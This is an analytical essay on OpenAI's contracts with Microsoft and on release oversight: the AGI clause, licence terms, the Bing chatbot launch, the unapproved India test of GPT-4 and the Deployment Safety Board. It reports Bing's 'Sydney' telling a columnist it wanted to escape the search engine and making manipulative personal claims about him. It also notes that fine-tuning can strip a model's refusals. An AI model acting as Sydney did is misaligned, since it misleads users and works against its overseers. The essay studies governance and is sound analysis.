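On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now serve all its products on any cloud, and that Microsoft's licence would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a revenue share through 2030, at an unchanged percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

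The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison took its phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. He was almost certainly right. The Financial Times' report in The Irish Times says outright that the companies scrapped the clause, and the other terms are consistent with that. The exclusive rights that would have ended at AGI no longer existed, and the revenue share and the licence both had fixed end dates, so an expert panel had nothing left to decide.

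The size of the cap is less certain. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* reports that The Information's single source put the total at $38 billion, while a source in The Irish Times expected an annual limit. The phrase "total cap" in the official text fits The Information's account better.

Press reports also conflict over what happens to the licence after 2032. The Irish Times wrote that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence "after 2032". Under the companies' text, which Microsoft also published on its own blog, the licence runs "through 2032" and becomes non-exclusive immediately. The newspaper gives no source for a longer right and probably misread the sentence. On the public evidence, the licence ends at the end of 2032, as the October agreement had already provided. The companies have not said whether Microsoft may keep running the models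 it has by then.

Three months later, on 28 July, Malik (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the companies had revised their partnership "again". Malik was most likely reporting April's news late. Every term in the article matches the April announcement, and the article cites no new document. In mid-November, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'OpenAI Is Going To Eat Microsoft Alive' Remark Returns* still described the April agreement as the one in force. Another revision was plausible, though, since the companies had changed their contract at least three times since the start of 2025, by SiliconANGLE's count.

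The word "and" in the April text could affect when OpenAI releases a product. OpenAI's products ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Malik and IBTimes UK replace "and" with "or", which would let OpenAI go elsewhere as soon as Azure lacks something the product needs. Under the actual wording, Microsoft could say that it cannot support the product yet but has chosen to, and OpenAI might have to wait while it catches up. The contract may well set a deadline or define the terms more sensibly, but if it doesn't, Microsoft could delay a launch this way without any veto over the model.

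What OpenAI can withhold from Microsoft also changed in April. The October agreement defined research methods to include models meant only for internal use or research. Microsoft therefore had rights even in models that OpenAI had decided not to sell, though those rights could end sooner than its rights in commercial models. In April OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had set up a process to stop transferring its frontier research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needs to commercialise the technology. If the October definition still applies, OpenAI can now withhold a model it considers too risky to sell, but the licence covers that model once OpenAI turns it into a product.

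### Was the clause a safety brake?

OpenAI's non-profit board had the power to declare AGI, but a declaration could not have stopped a release. If the board had declared AGI in 2024 and Microsoft had lost its rights to the new model, OpenAI could still have put that model into ChatGPT the next day. If the board had thought the model too dangerous for anyone to use, it would have needed to stop OpenAI's managers from launching it, which it could have done without declaring AGI.

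The clause was also poorly suited to holding back dangerous models, because its trigger depended on a model's general ability and earnings, not on the harm it could do. A model that was very good at breaking into computer networks but poor at law, accounting and most other jobs would not have been AGI under the charter's definition. It might never have earned much either, so Microsoft's licence would have covered it. Yet a harmless system that did most jobs well and made a great deal of money could have ended Microsoft's access.

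The board could have declared AGI for reasons unrelated to safety. After October 2025, a verified declaration would have freed OpenAI from sharing its revenue and let it sell its API on other clouds. If The Information's figure for the cap is right, the revenue share alone was worth tens of billions of dollars. The panel could have rejected a false claim of AGI, but it had no stated role in judging whether OpenAI was making a true claim for financial reasons.

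Still, the clause had some value for safety before October 2025, because it limited who would hold the most powerful models. A developer's restrictions are less effective if a partner has its own copy of the model and applies different rules. NDTV Profit's *This $500-Million Microsoft Deal Could Give ByteDance A Way Around* relays a report from The Information, based on unnamed sources, that Microsoft was negotiating to sell cloud services to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, largely so that ByteDance could use OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not let Chinese technology companies use its models directly, and the talks reportedly worried it. OpenAI was mostly concerned that rivals would copy its models, but the same problem would arise if it restricted a model for safety reasons and Microsoft did not. Under the old clause, if OpenAI had built AGI, its board could have withheld it from Microsoft altogether.

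The clause may also have been useful as a threat. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's technology, and its revenue from commercial dealings with OpenAI, including the revenue share, was about €21.6 billion in the year to June 2026, according to TecnoAndroid. Planning documents from early 2023, which came out in the Musk trial, set a target of $92 billion in returns on Microsoft's early investments, Mint reported. OpenAI's board could put all this at risk by declaring that the clause's condition had been met, and Microsoft could not plan around that because nobody knew when it would happen. The person who told the Financial Times that Microsoft had traded exclusivity for certainty was also glad to be free of "the constant drama at OpenAI".

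That trade is the best evidence that the clause had bargaining value, though the account of it comes from one side. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes a different exchange, in which Microsoft gave up exclusivity and no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue. Both exchanges were part of the same deal, and OpenAI also needed to settle the dispute about Amazon, so it's impossible to say how much the clause alone was worth.

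Carrying out the threat to cut Microsoft off would have hurt OpenAI, because it would have put the board in conflict with the company that ran many of OpenAI's models. In an early 2026 document for investors, OpenAI said that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" and warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, as Deccan Herald's *OpenAI IPO Risk* reported. In October 2025, OpenAI had promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

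OpenAI's published gains from the April deal were also commercial. It can sell on more clouds, and there is a limit on what it owes Microsoft. Neither company announced any new safety condition on Microsoft's use of the models, and the phrase about guardrails did not reappear, though it may still be in the contract. The clause OpenAI traded away in April was mostly about money. Its bigger loss on safety grounds came in October 2025, when it gave up the power to keep AGI from Microsoft.

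### The promise to help a safer rival

OpenAI's charter also promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. This commitment, which had more to do with safety than the AGI clause did, was meant to avoid a race in which developers skip precautions for fear of losing.

In 2019 the Microsoft deal led to a dispute inside OpenAI over this promise. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was then a senior researcher at OpenAI. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that, according to his notes, a provision added late in the negotiations let Microsoft block mergers.

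That would have mattered if a careful rival had been a year ahead of OpenAI. The most complete way to help would have been to merge with the rival, so that OpenAI's staff, models and money all went to the leading project. Microsoft might then have ended up with a small share of a company it had never chosen to invest in, and it could have refused consent. OpenAI could still have stopped training new models, shared its safety research or lent the rival some of its researchers. Lending computing power would have been harder, because much of it was Microsoft's.

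Such a provision has an ordinary explanation. An investor putting $1 billion into a company wants to be able to block a merger on bad terms, and consent rights over mergers are common. Microsoft could have asked for one without considering the charter. The effect on the charter's promise would have been the same, but the provision is poor evidence that Microsoft wanted to weaken OpenAI's commitment to safety.

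The notes record one participant's view of the dispute, and Amodei later founded a competitor. But they are more specific than anything the companies have published on the subject, since neither the October 2025 nor the April 2026 announcement mentions mergers. If the notes are accurate, Microsoft gained a veto over one way of ending a race between developers. The veto would not have let it stop OpenAI from pausing its own work so that a safer rival could go first.

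## Can a partner force a release, or release the model itself?

No published contract term lets Microsoft, Amazon or Google make a developer release a model to the public. But Microsoft has a licence to run OpenAI's models itself, which can have much the same effect. In February 2023 it made GPT-4 available to the public about five weeks before OpenAI did, reportedly after OpenAI had advised it to slow down.

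### Four terms that people confuse

The claim that a developer "has to give its models" to a partner can mean several things. Suppose Larkspur has finished a model, and its tests suggest the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Larkspur wants to keep the model in the laboratory, but it has a contract with Bexley.

| Term in the contract | What it means for Larkspur's model | Does Microsoft have it with OpenAI? |
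|---|---|---|
| Duty to release | Larkspur must offer the model to the public | No published term says so |
| Duty to deliver | Larkspur must give Bexley a working copy, which Bexley may study but not sell | Not stated, though the licence implies some delivery |
| Licence to ship | Bexley may offer its customers any model it has received | Yes, through 2032 |
| Launch-order rule | If Larkspur releases the model, it must appear on Bexley's cloud first | Yes, with an exception |

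Only the duty to release overrides Larkspur directly. But a duty to deliver and a licence to ship can together get the model to the public just as surely, if both cover unreleased models. Bexley could then sell its own copy without having to force Larkspur to release the model. Either term is much weaker alone, since Bexley needs both a copy and the right to sell it. The launch-order rule has no effect while Larkspur keeps the model back.

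### What OpenAI's staff feared in 2019

Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI, that some of the company's safety staff were alarmed in 2019 to learn what it had promised Microsoft in return for investment. They worried that those promises would make it hard to prevent a model's deployment if it turned out to be unsafe.

Hao drew on interviews with OpenAI's staff and on internal documents. Her account is good evidence that some employees had this fear, but it doesn't quote a clause that required a release. The fear would have made sense without one. If OpenAI had to deliver its models and Microsoft could sell them, Microsoft could have sold a model even after the safety staff persuaded OpenAI's managers to wait. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for money and computers, so it might have found it hard to refuse a request even when it had the legal right to.

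The New Yorker's account of the same negotiations, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, mentions no such clause either. When Altman denied that the provision on mergers existed, Amodei read it aloud to him and got a colleague to confirm it. (Altman says he doesn't remember this.) Someone who read the contract that closely would surely have objected to a duty to release dangerous models, and the published extracts from Amodei's notes contain no such objection. This is weak evidence, because the public has seen only a small part of them.

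The agreements announced in October 2025 and April 2026 give Microsoft rights to use OpenAI's models, sell them and launch them first. Neither announcement includes a right to demand that OpenAI release a model, and no reported exhibit from the Musk trial contains one. The contracts are private, so such a right could exist without having been made public.

A duty to release would also be hard to enforce. OpenAI decides when training is over, and it could nearly always say that a model needed another month of testing. Microsoft would have to persuade a court that the model was ready, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. A deadline for delivering a copy is easier to check and more valuable to a company that wants to build products.

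One published term does restrict OpenAI's release of open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". The word "now" suggests that the earlier contract had forbidden such releases or required Microsoft's consent, though OpenAI had published two open-weight models that August, perhaps with Microsoft's agreement. The companies did not disclose the criteria. If the criteria set a ceiling on capability, the most likely reason is commercial, since a customer who can download a model has less reason to pay for it on Azure. The April 2026 announcement doesn't mention open-weight models, so it is unclear whether the restriction still applies.

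Anthropic's obligations are harder to establish. When Amazon and Anthropic announced their partnership in 2023, they said developers would have access to Anthropic's "future foundation models" through Bedrock. This could reflect a duty to deliver every new model or only a general plan, because the announcement sets no deadline and doesn't include the word "all". The distribution agreement would settle the question, but Rijo's list of the exhibits to Anthropic's registration statement includes two office leases and no agreement about distributing models.

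### How a licence becomes a right to deploy

A trained model is mostly a large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. To run it, a company also needs inference code, which uses the weights to process a user's request and return an answer. Fine-tuning code lets the company train the model further and change how it behaves, including which requests it refuses.

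Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft keeps its rights to all three, along with the model's architecture. A company that has these materials can copy the weights to its own data centre, adjust the model, add its own filters and build the result into a product without sending any requests to OpenAI's computers. OpenAI would need a right in the contract or a court order to stop it.

A customer that only rents access is in a much weaker position. *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), a Microsoft notice to business customers, shows both arrangements in Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. Copilot uses some OpenAI models that Microsoft operates itself. From July 2026 it could also use models running on OpenAI's infrastructure, unless the customer's administrator switched them off. If OpenAI shut down a model on its own machines, Copilot would lose it immediately,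 whereas the models Microsoft operates would keep running until Microsoft stopped them.

OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX shows how much the ability to threaten to cut off supply matters. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It proposed a cutoff date of 12 November, then extended it. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that in December the two sides agreed to continue, with stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs. OpenAI has no published right to cut off Microsoft's access before the licence ends.

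The licence probably doesn't cover models that OpenAI uses only internally. Once a model is commercial, Microsoft can choose when to put it into its own products and what safeguards to add. It may also be able to keep the model running after OpenAI withdraws it. For example, if OpenAI withdrew a model from ChatGPT days after launch because a simple trick defeated its safeguards, none of the published terms would require Microsoft to withdraw it too. Microsoft probably would, to protect its own reputation. The contract may well contain a recall clause, but without one OpenAI could only ask Microsoft to withdraw the model.

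Models released to a few selected users are a harder case. Suppose OpenAI sells access to a model that is very good at finding security flaws, but only to twenty vetted companies. Such a model is not obviously for internal use or research only, so Microsoft could argue that the licence covers it and that Azure may offer it more widely. OpenAI would answer that the restriction was part of the product. The public terms don't settle this, even though developers tend to choose a limited release for models they consider dangerous.

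In the October text, the phrase "with appropriate safety guardrails" applies to Microsoft's rights in models developed after AGI, so it doesn't cover ordinary commercial models. It also concerns models that Microsoft already has, so OpenAI could use it to stop a deployment altogether only if the contract let OpenAI decide that no available guardrail was good enough.

### The launch of Bing's chatbot

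Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot on 7 February 2023. A limited preview opened the same day for people who signed up, and the company planned to extend it to millions within weeks, Fortune (2023) reported.

Microsoft did not name the model at the time, but it later told the British government that the chatbot ran on a mixture of its own and OpenAI's technology, including GPT-4 (Microsoft, 2023). OpenAI did not release GPT-4 under its own name until 14 March. According to Neowin, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, Bing had used a version still under development.

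That version may have lacked much of the training that OpenAI gave its own. A commenter in *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, an online forum thread, pointed out that GPT-4 had finished its main training in August 2022 and that OpenAI then spent about six months fine-tuning it with human feedback. Bing's chatbot tended to repeat itself, which the commenter took as a sign that Microsoft had received the August model and tuned it separately. This is a reasonable guess, and if it is right, Microsoft had a broad licence but not OpenAI's best version. That would fit with Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, which says that Microsoft's own researchers and engineers complained of having no direct access to OpenAI's models.

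Microsoft chose the release date for Bing's chatbot. The Journal's sources said OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move more slowly because the model needed more training and reducing its inaccurate and bizarre answers would take time. TheWrap's headline, *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, blamed Microsoft. Microsoft had commercial reasons to hurry. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, sooner than Microsoft's employees had expected, and Engadget notes that Bing's traffic rose by 15% soon after its own chatbot arrived.

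Within a week, by 14 February, users were describing the chatbot as argumentative and "unhinged" (Pringle, 2023, *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*). The New York Times then published a front-page conversation in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it loved him. It also claimed that he was unhappily married (Mollman, 2023).

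Both companies tried to reassure the public, but Microsoft ran the service, so Microsoft changed it. It capped the number of messages per conversation and per user per day, and later relaxed the caps. In its statement to the British government, it said the conversation limit was meant to reduce "conversational drift", the tendency of the chatbot's behaviour to wander as an exchange went on. It also said that it had tested the underlying model with OpenAI before the launch, and that its staff had then run many rounds of tests on the chatbot itself, acting as both attackers and ordinary users. Either the tests missed the problem, or Microsoft did not think the results justified waiting.

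The evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI had no power to stop the launch. A photograph in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) shows Altman at Microsoft's event. His presence looks more like that of a partner who had argued for a delay and then accepted the decision than one whose refusal Microsoft had overridden. OpenAI may have had a right to object that it chose not to use, or it may have had no such right and seen no point in a public quarrel with its main investor. Either way, if the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI's warning worked like a consultation right, in that Microsoft listened to it but launched anyway.

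Bing did little harm, and Microsoft could fix much of the problem within days because the failures were easy to see and were mostly upsetting conversations. If a model could give someone usable instructions for a weapon, limiting the length of later conversations would do nothing about answers it had already given. For such a model, the decision before launch matters much more than the ability to make changes afterwards, and in Bing's case that decision was Microsoft's.

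### Refusing a model or adding safeguards

The same control over its own products lets a partner be stricter than the developer. Microsoft told the British government that after any joint review with OpenAI, it separately reviewed the model as part of a particular product and checked whether the added safeguards worked. It had also switched on its content filter by default for Meta's Llama 2, which it hosted for customers. Meta had published the weights for others to run, so Microsoft could make its own service safer without changing Meta's release.

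Microsoft has since turned this into a more formal process. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for five kinds of dangerous capability: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company looks for early signs of these capabilities and assesses a model more deeply where it finds them. It then considers security and safety measures before making what it calls a "risk-informed deployment decision".

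Microsoft's summary of the framework, written for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, says the framework applies to both "development and deployment" of highly capable models. That could include a model that OpenAI trained and Microsoft deploys. Microsoft's broader rules are clearer. *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026) says the company's revised Responsible AI Standard has separate requirements for models, cloud services and applications, and for models Microsoft builds and those it only deploys. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* adds that a central team process must verify before release that risks have been addressed. These are internal rules that Microsoft can change, and they give OpenAI no right to insist on a stricter review, but they give Microsoft's managers an established point at which to refuse a release.

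Amazon and Google have published comparable frameworks, but mainly for models they develop themselves. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) commits Amazon not to deploy any of its models that cross the framework's danger thresholds without adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly sets capability levels at which Google's models need more protection. Neither framework commits the company to testing Claude in the same way before selling it.

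Amazon lets other companies set some of the rules for the models they sell through its cloud service. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* warns customers that a model may come with the seller's own licence terms. A developer can use such terms to forbid dangerous uses, even by customers it has never dealt with directly. Amazon still decides what appears in its catalogue, unless it has promised to carry a developer's models, and a cloud company could leave a model out without having a formal safety framework.

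### What a refusal can stop

A cloud partner's refusal to carry a model hurts the developer less if the developer has other ways to sell it. Suppose Larkspur makes half its sales directly and half through clouds, roughly as Anthropic does. If Bexley is the only cloud, its refusal puts half of the new model's expected sales at risk. If Larkspur sells equally through three clouds, the refusal puts a sixth at risk. If half of Bexley's customers then buy the model elsewhere, Larkspur loses only a twelfth of its expected sales.

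These figures are based on the assumption that customers can move easily, but many cannot. A bank that keeps its data on Azure may wait months for its security staff to approve another supplier. Anthropic also pays heavily to sell through existing cloud accounts. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's fees to sales partners, a group that includes the clouds, rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Even so, one partner's refusal would delay some customers but leave the model on sale.

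OpenAI was far more exposed to Microsoft while its API ran only on Azure. That changed in 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a strategic partnership with Amazon and a $50 billion investment from it, part of a $110 billion funding round. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI already had agreements with both Amazon's and Google's clouds by the time Microsoft gave up exclusivity in April.

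The Azure-first rule has an oddly worded exception, which SiliconANGLE (2026) also quotes, for products Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support. This wording could still let Microsoft block some releases. Suppose OpenAI wants to release a product that Azure can run, and Microsoft rejects it as unsafe. Microsoft has chosen not to support the product, but it can't claim to be unable to. Read literally, the exception doesn't apply, so the product must still launch first on Azure, where Microsoft won't allow it. OpenAI would then have to persuade Microsoft or keep the product off every other cloud too.

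Foley paraphrases the exception as covering cases where Microsoft is "unable or unwilling", which would let OpenAI go straight to Amazon or Google after a refusal. Her reading makes more commercial sense, because OpenAI had just bargained for the right to sell on any cloud and is unlikely to have knowingly let Microsoft block that right by declining a product. If the contract follows the published wording, Microsoft has something close to a veto over new OpenAI products, though nothing in the announcement suggests that either company intended one.

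## Did the joint Microsoft–OpenAI safety board control releases?

In October 2015, two months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose a Safety Board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. The email later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. Altman and Musk would be the board's first two members, and they might add three more over the following year. In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint body with a similar purpose, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). No public account describes the DSB refusing a release. In late 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on the public without the DSB's approval, and in 2023 Altman reportedly told a colleague that a new model didn't need that approval.

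### The proposal for a second key

The published summaries of the email don't include a voting rule for the safety board, so they don't show whether one member could have blocked a release. On a two-person board that had to agree, Altman and Musk would each have had a veto, just as either of two officers at a missile base can prevent a launch by not turning a key. On a five-person board that decided by majority, three members could have released a model over Musk's objection.

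In the same email that offered Musk a share in the safety sign-off, Altman asked him for another $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction".

In another email from before the launch, published on OpenAI's website, Altman promised a rule with more legal force. The bylaws would require the "consent of the Board" before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. By "the Board" he probably meant the directors. It is unclear whether OpenAI adopted such a bylaw.

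Under the guidelines OpenAI published in December 2023, its executives decide whether to release a model and the directors may reverse the decision, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases*. The 2015 promise had the opposite default, since a dangerous model would have stayed unreleased until the directors agreed to release it. Because the 2023 guidelines let a model go out unless the directors object, directors offer little protection if they hear about it late or receive incomplete information. Bloomberg mentioned no role for Microsoft.

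If Musk had held a personal key, he might have ended up with the power to block a rival's models, because he left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. OpenAI's founders faced a similar problem in 2017, when Musk wanted control of the for-profit company they were planning. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman testified that his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to that control when he died, and that Musk said he might pass it to his children. Giving the key to a company avoids the problem of inheritance, but a company can also become a competitor, as Microsoft has.

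### What Microsoft disclosed about the DSB

Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in its statement for the British government's AI safety summit. The process ran roughly as follows:

1. Microsoft and OpenAI agree on capability thresholds. A model that reaches one needs a review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which most likely means its use in other products.
2. Staff prepare detailed documents on how the two companies have identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. They draw on Microsoft's internal rules for responsible AI and OpenAI's experience of building and deploying advanced systems. Where appropriate, the documents cover attacks by testers and evaluations by outsiders.
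3. The DSB reviews the model. Part of its job is "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model can do.
4. Microsoft then carries out its own separate review of each product.

Microsoft wrote that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through the joint review, and that it expected the process to change over time.

Because of the last step, Microsoft could keep an unsafe model out of its own products without the DSB, and OpenAI could likewise keep a model out of ChatGPT. A joint board therefore adds a new power only if it lets either company stop the other's releases. Otherwise it is a way to share test results and opinions, which can still be valuable.

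The public description doesn't establish which of these the DSB was. Microsoft didn't disclose the members' names, the number of seats each company held, the thresholds, or the voting rule. It also didn't explain what happened if the two companies disagreed or if the board refused.

Suppose the imaginary developer Larkspur and its partner Bexley each appoint three members to such a board, and everyone votes with their employer. If Larkspur wants to release a model and Bexley objects, the vote ties three to three. If a tie lets the release go ahead, Bexley has only a right to be consulted, but if a tie blocks it, each company can veto the other's releases. If Larkspur instead appoints four members to Bexley's three, Larkspur wins every dispute, including those about Bexley's own products.

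Microsoft called the process a "review" in 2023 and never claimed that the DSB could block a release. In June 2024, Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw went a little further, saying in a New York Times report carried by NZ Herald that a safety body had "reviewed and approved" the company's first technology based on GPT-4. This suggests Microsoft at least treated approval as a normal step before launch.

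However, Shaw attributed the approval to "a predecessor to the safety board", while Microsoft said in 2023 that the DSB itself had reviewed GPT-4 under processes that dated from 2021. The two accounts may be compatible if an earlier committee used the same processes and the companies later renamed or rebuilt it. In that case, it is unclear what kind of body existed in late 2022, when Microsoft ran its test in India.

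### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft announced its new Bing chatbot in February 2023, but people in India had been using a version of it for months. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* traced complaints about a chatbot called "Sidney" to November 2022. One complaint on Microsoft's user forum was dated 23 November, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Mollman also reported that the test took place well before the chatbot's conversation with Kevin Roose made it notorious. The dispute is over which model Microsoft used and whether it had permission.

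In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, told The New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the DSB's approval. In his account, the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching it more widely. His account was secondhand, so it would not settle the matter on its own.

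Microsoft's account changed several times. In February 2023, according to Semafor, the company said that its tests in India had begun in late 2020 and used "earlier models". In March, GeekWire reported that Microsoft had confirmed that the new Bing's preview had run on GPT-4, but that statement did not cover the tests in India. In June 2024, Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

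Microsoft later withdrew that denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). The article dates the reversal to after The New Yorker's investigation of Altman in April 2026. This is a second-hand account, and the date in particular needs confirmation. If the reversal is real, Shaw's denial was wrong. The February 2023 statement could still be partly true, because Microsoft may have started the test with older models in 2020 and added GPT-4 two years later.

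The reversal also changes how much weight Kokotajlo's claim deserves. In 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* told readers not to expect sensational allegations from the group of former employees he belonged to. It noted that his only specific complaint was about Bing and that Microsoft denied it. That was fair at the time, but it relied on a denial that Microsoft has apparently abandoned.

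The New Yorker's investigation supports Kokotajlo's claim that the approval was missing. In a passage thezvi quotes, the magazine reported that Microsoft gave people in India an early version of ChatGPT "without completing a required safety review". On that wording, a review may have begun. The magazine probably meant the Bing chatbot. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

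Madhyamam Online adds that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. This is doubtful, because the New Yorker's passage on India mentions no such advice, and Madhyamam Online also says that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test at the time. Madhyamam Online may have confused this supposed advice with the warning that OpenAI reportedly gave before Bing's launch in February 2023.

Microsoft most likely started the test before the DSB, or whatever body then did its work, had approved it. In that case, Microsoft bypassed the board rather than defying a refusal. The same body approved the wider launch a few months later. Microsoft could perhaps argue that a small experiment was not a "release" and so needed no review. But the Indian version's users were ordinary members of the public, and The New Yorker's description of the review as "required" suggests that OpenAI's staff did not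 accept such an exception.

Nothing in the public record suggests that Microsoft suffered for it. In January 2023, about two months after the complaint on its forum, Microsoft committed roughly another $10 billion to OpenAI. It launched Bing's chatbot in February. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that its researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the technology's potential harms before the launch, but soon after the launch users encountered the kind of behaviour that users in India had already complained about in writing.

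Microsoft could run the test because it operated Bing and evidently had a working copy of the model. The two companies had promised each other to seek the DSB's approval, but that promise did not physically prevent either of them from acting alone.

### The GPT-4 features that lacked approval

OpenAI's directors were also supposed to oversee releases, but they learned about the India test by accident. According to The New Yorker, Altman briefed them for many hours in December 2022 without mentioning it. As one director, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, was leaving, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. OpenAI's lead lawyer has reportedly disputed the account of what Altman kept from the directors.

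A second dispute arose from the same meeting, where Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4, which OpenAI was preparing to release. Helen Toner, a director who specialised in AI policy, asked for the documents and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one that let customers fine-tune the model for their own tasks and one that deployed it as a personal assistant.

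Both features deserved separate review, even if the panel had already approved GPT-4 itself. A customer who can fine-tune a model may be able to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so test results from the original version no longer apply to the one people are using. A personal assistant can act on a user's behalf, for example by sending messages, so its mistakes can do more damage than a wrong answer on a screen.

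The New Yorker doesn't name the panel. It was probably the DSB, since Microsoft says the DSB reviewed GPT-4, but it could have been a committee within OpenAI. It is also unclear whether the panel had refused the two features, was still considering them or had never received them. The magazine doesn't report that OpenAI released either feature without approval. So Altman is accused of misinforming the directors about a review, not of overriding it.

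Altman may have believed what he told them. A company with several features under review can easily lose track of which ones have passed, and the magazine prints no explanation from him. At Musk's trial, former directors testified that the board removed him over "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered, "I believe so." This testimony is evidence of how each side sees his character, but it doesn't establish what he knew in December 2022.

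Toner got an accurate answer only because she had asked for the documents. If the panel had reported directly to the directors, they would not have needed Altman's summary, and they might have learned about India from the same report.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

In 2023, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4. Altman apparently told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the model didn't need safety approval, and cited Jason Kwon, the general counsel. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, recorded this in the memos about Altman that he sent to other directors that autumn, according to The New Yorker. When Murati messaged Kwon to check, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

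On 6 May 2026, the court in Musk's case saw a video of Murati's deposition, her sworn pre-trial testimony. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided the model could skip the deployment safety board. She confirmed that Kwon's account and Altman's were "not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered no, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Her quoted testimony refers only to a new model. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo based on The New Yorker's report, which is very likely correct because the details match closely.

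The evidence is better here than in the other two disputes. Murati now runs a competing AI company, and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, so neither is a neutral witness. But Kwon wrote his message at the time, before any lawsuit, and he still works for OpenAI. A company representative told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal", which is not a denial. It is fairly safe to conclude that Kwon had not given the clearance Altman described. Whether Altman lied or misunderstood an earlier conversation is harder to establish.

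There was a reasonable argument for exempting GPT-4 Turbo. The thresholds Microsoft described depend on what a model can do, and a cheaper version of a model the DSB had already reviewed might not reach a new one. Kwon may have given that advice in good faith. But if OpenAI's lawyers could decide alone which models the joint board saw, OpenAI controlled the board's agenda, whatever the voting rule. None of the accounts describes Murati, Kwon or Altman asking Microsoft whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

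Some reports call the body "internal", and Shopifreaks describes it as OpenAI's own deployment safety board (DSB). Microsoft used the same name for the joint body, so the two were probably the same board. If so, Microsoft's absence from the story suggests that OpenAI's staff had come to think of the DSB mainly as one of their own procedures.

The dispute in this case was over whether to submit GPT-4 Turbo to the DSB at all, so the board did not reject the release. It remains unclear whether the board eventually reviewed the model. Murati doubted her chief executive and checked, and if that led to a review, she prevented the release from bypassing the board.

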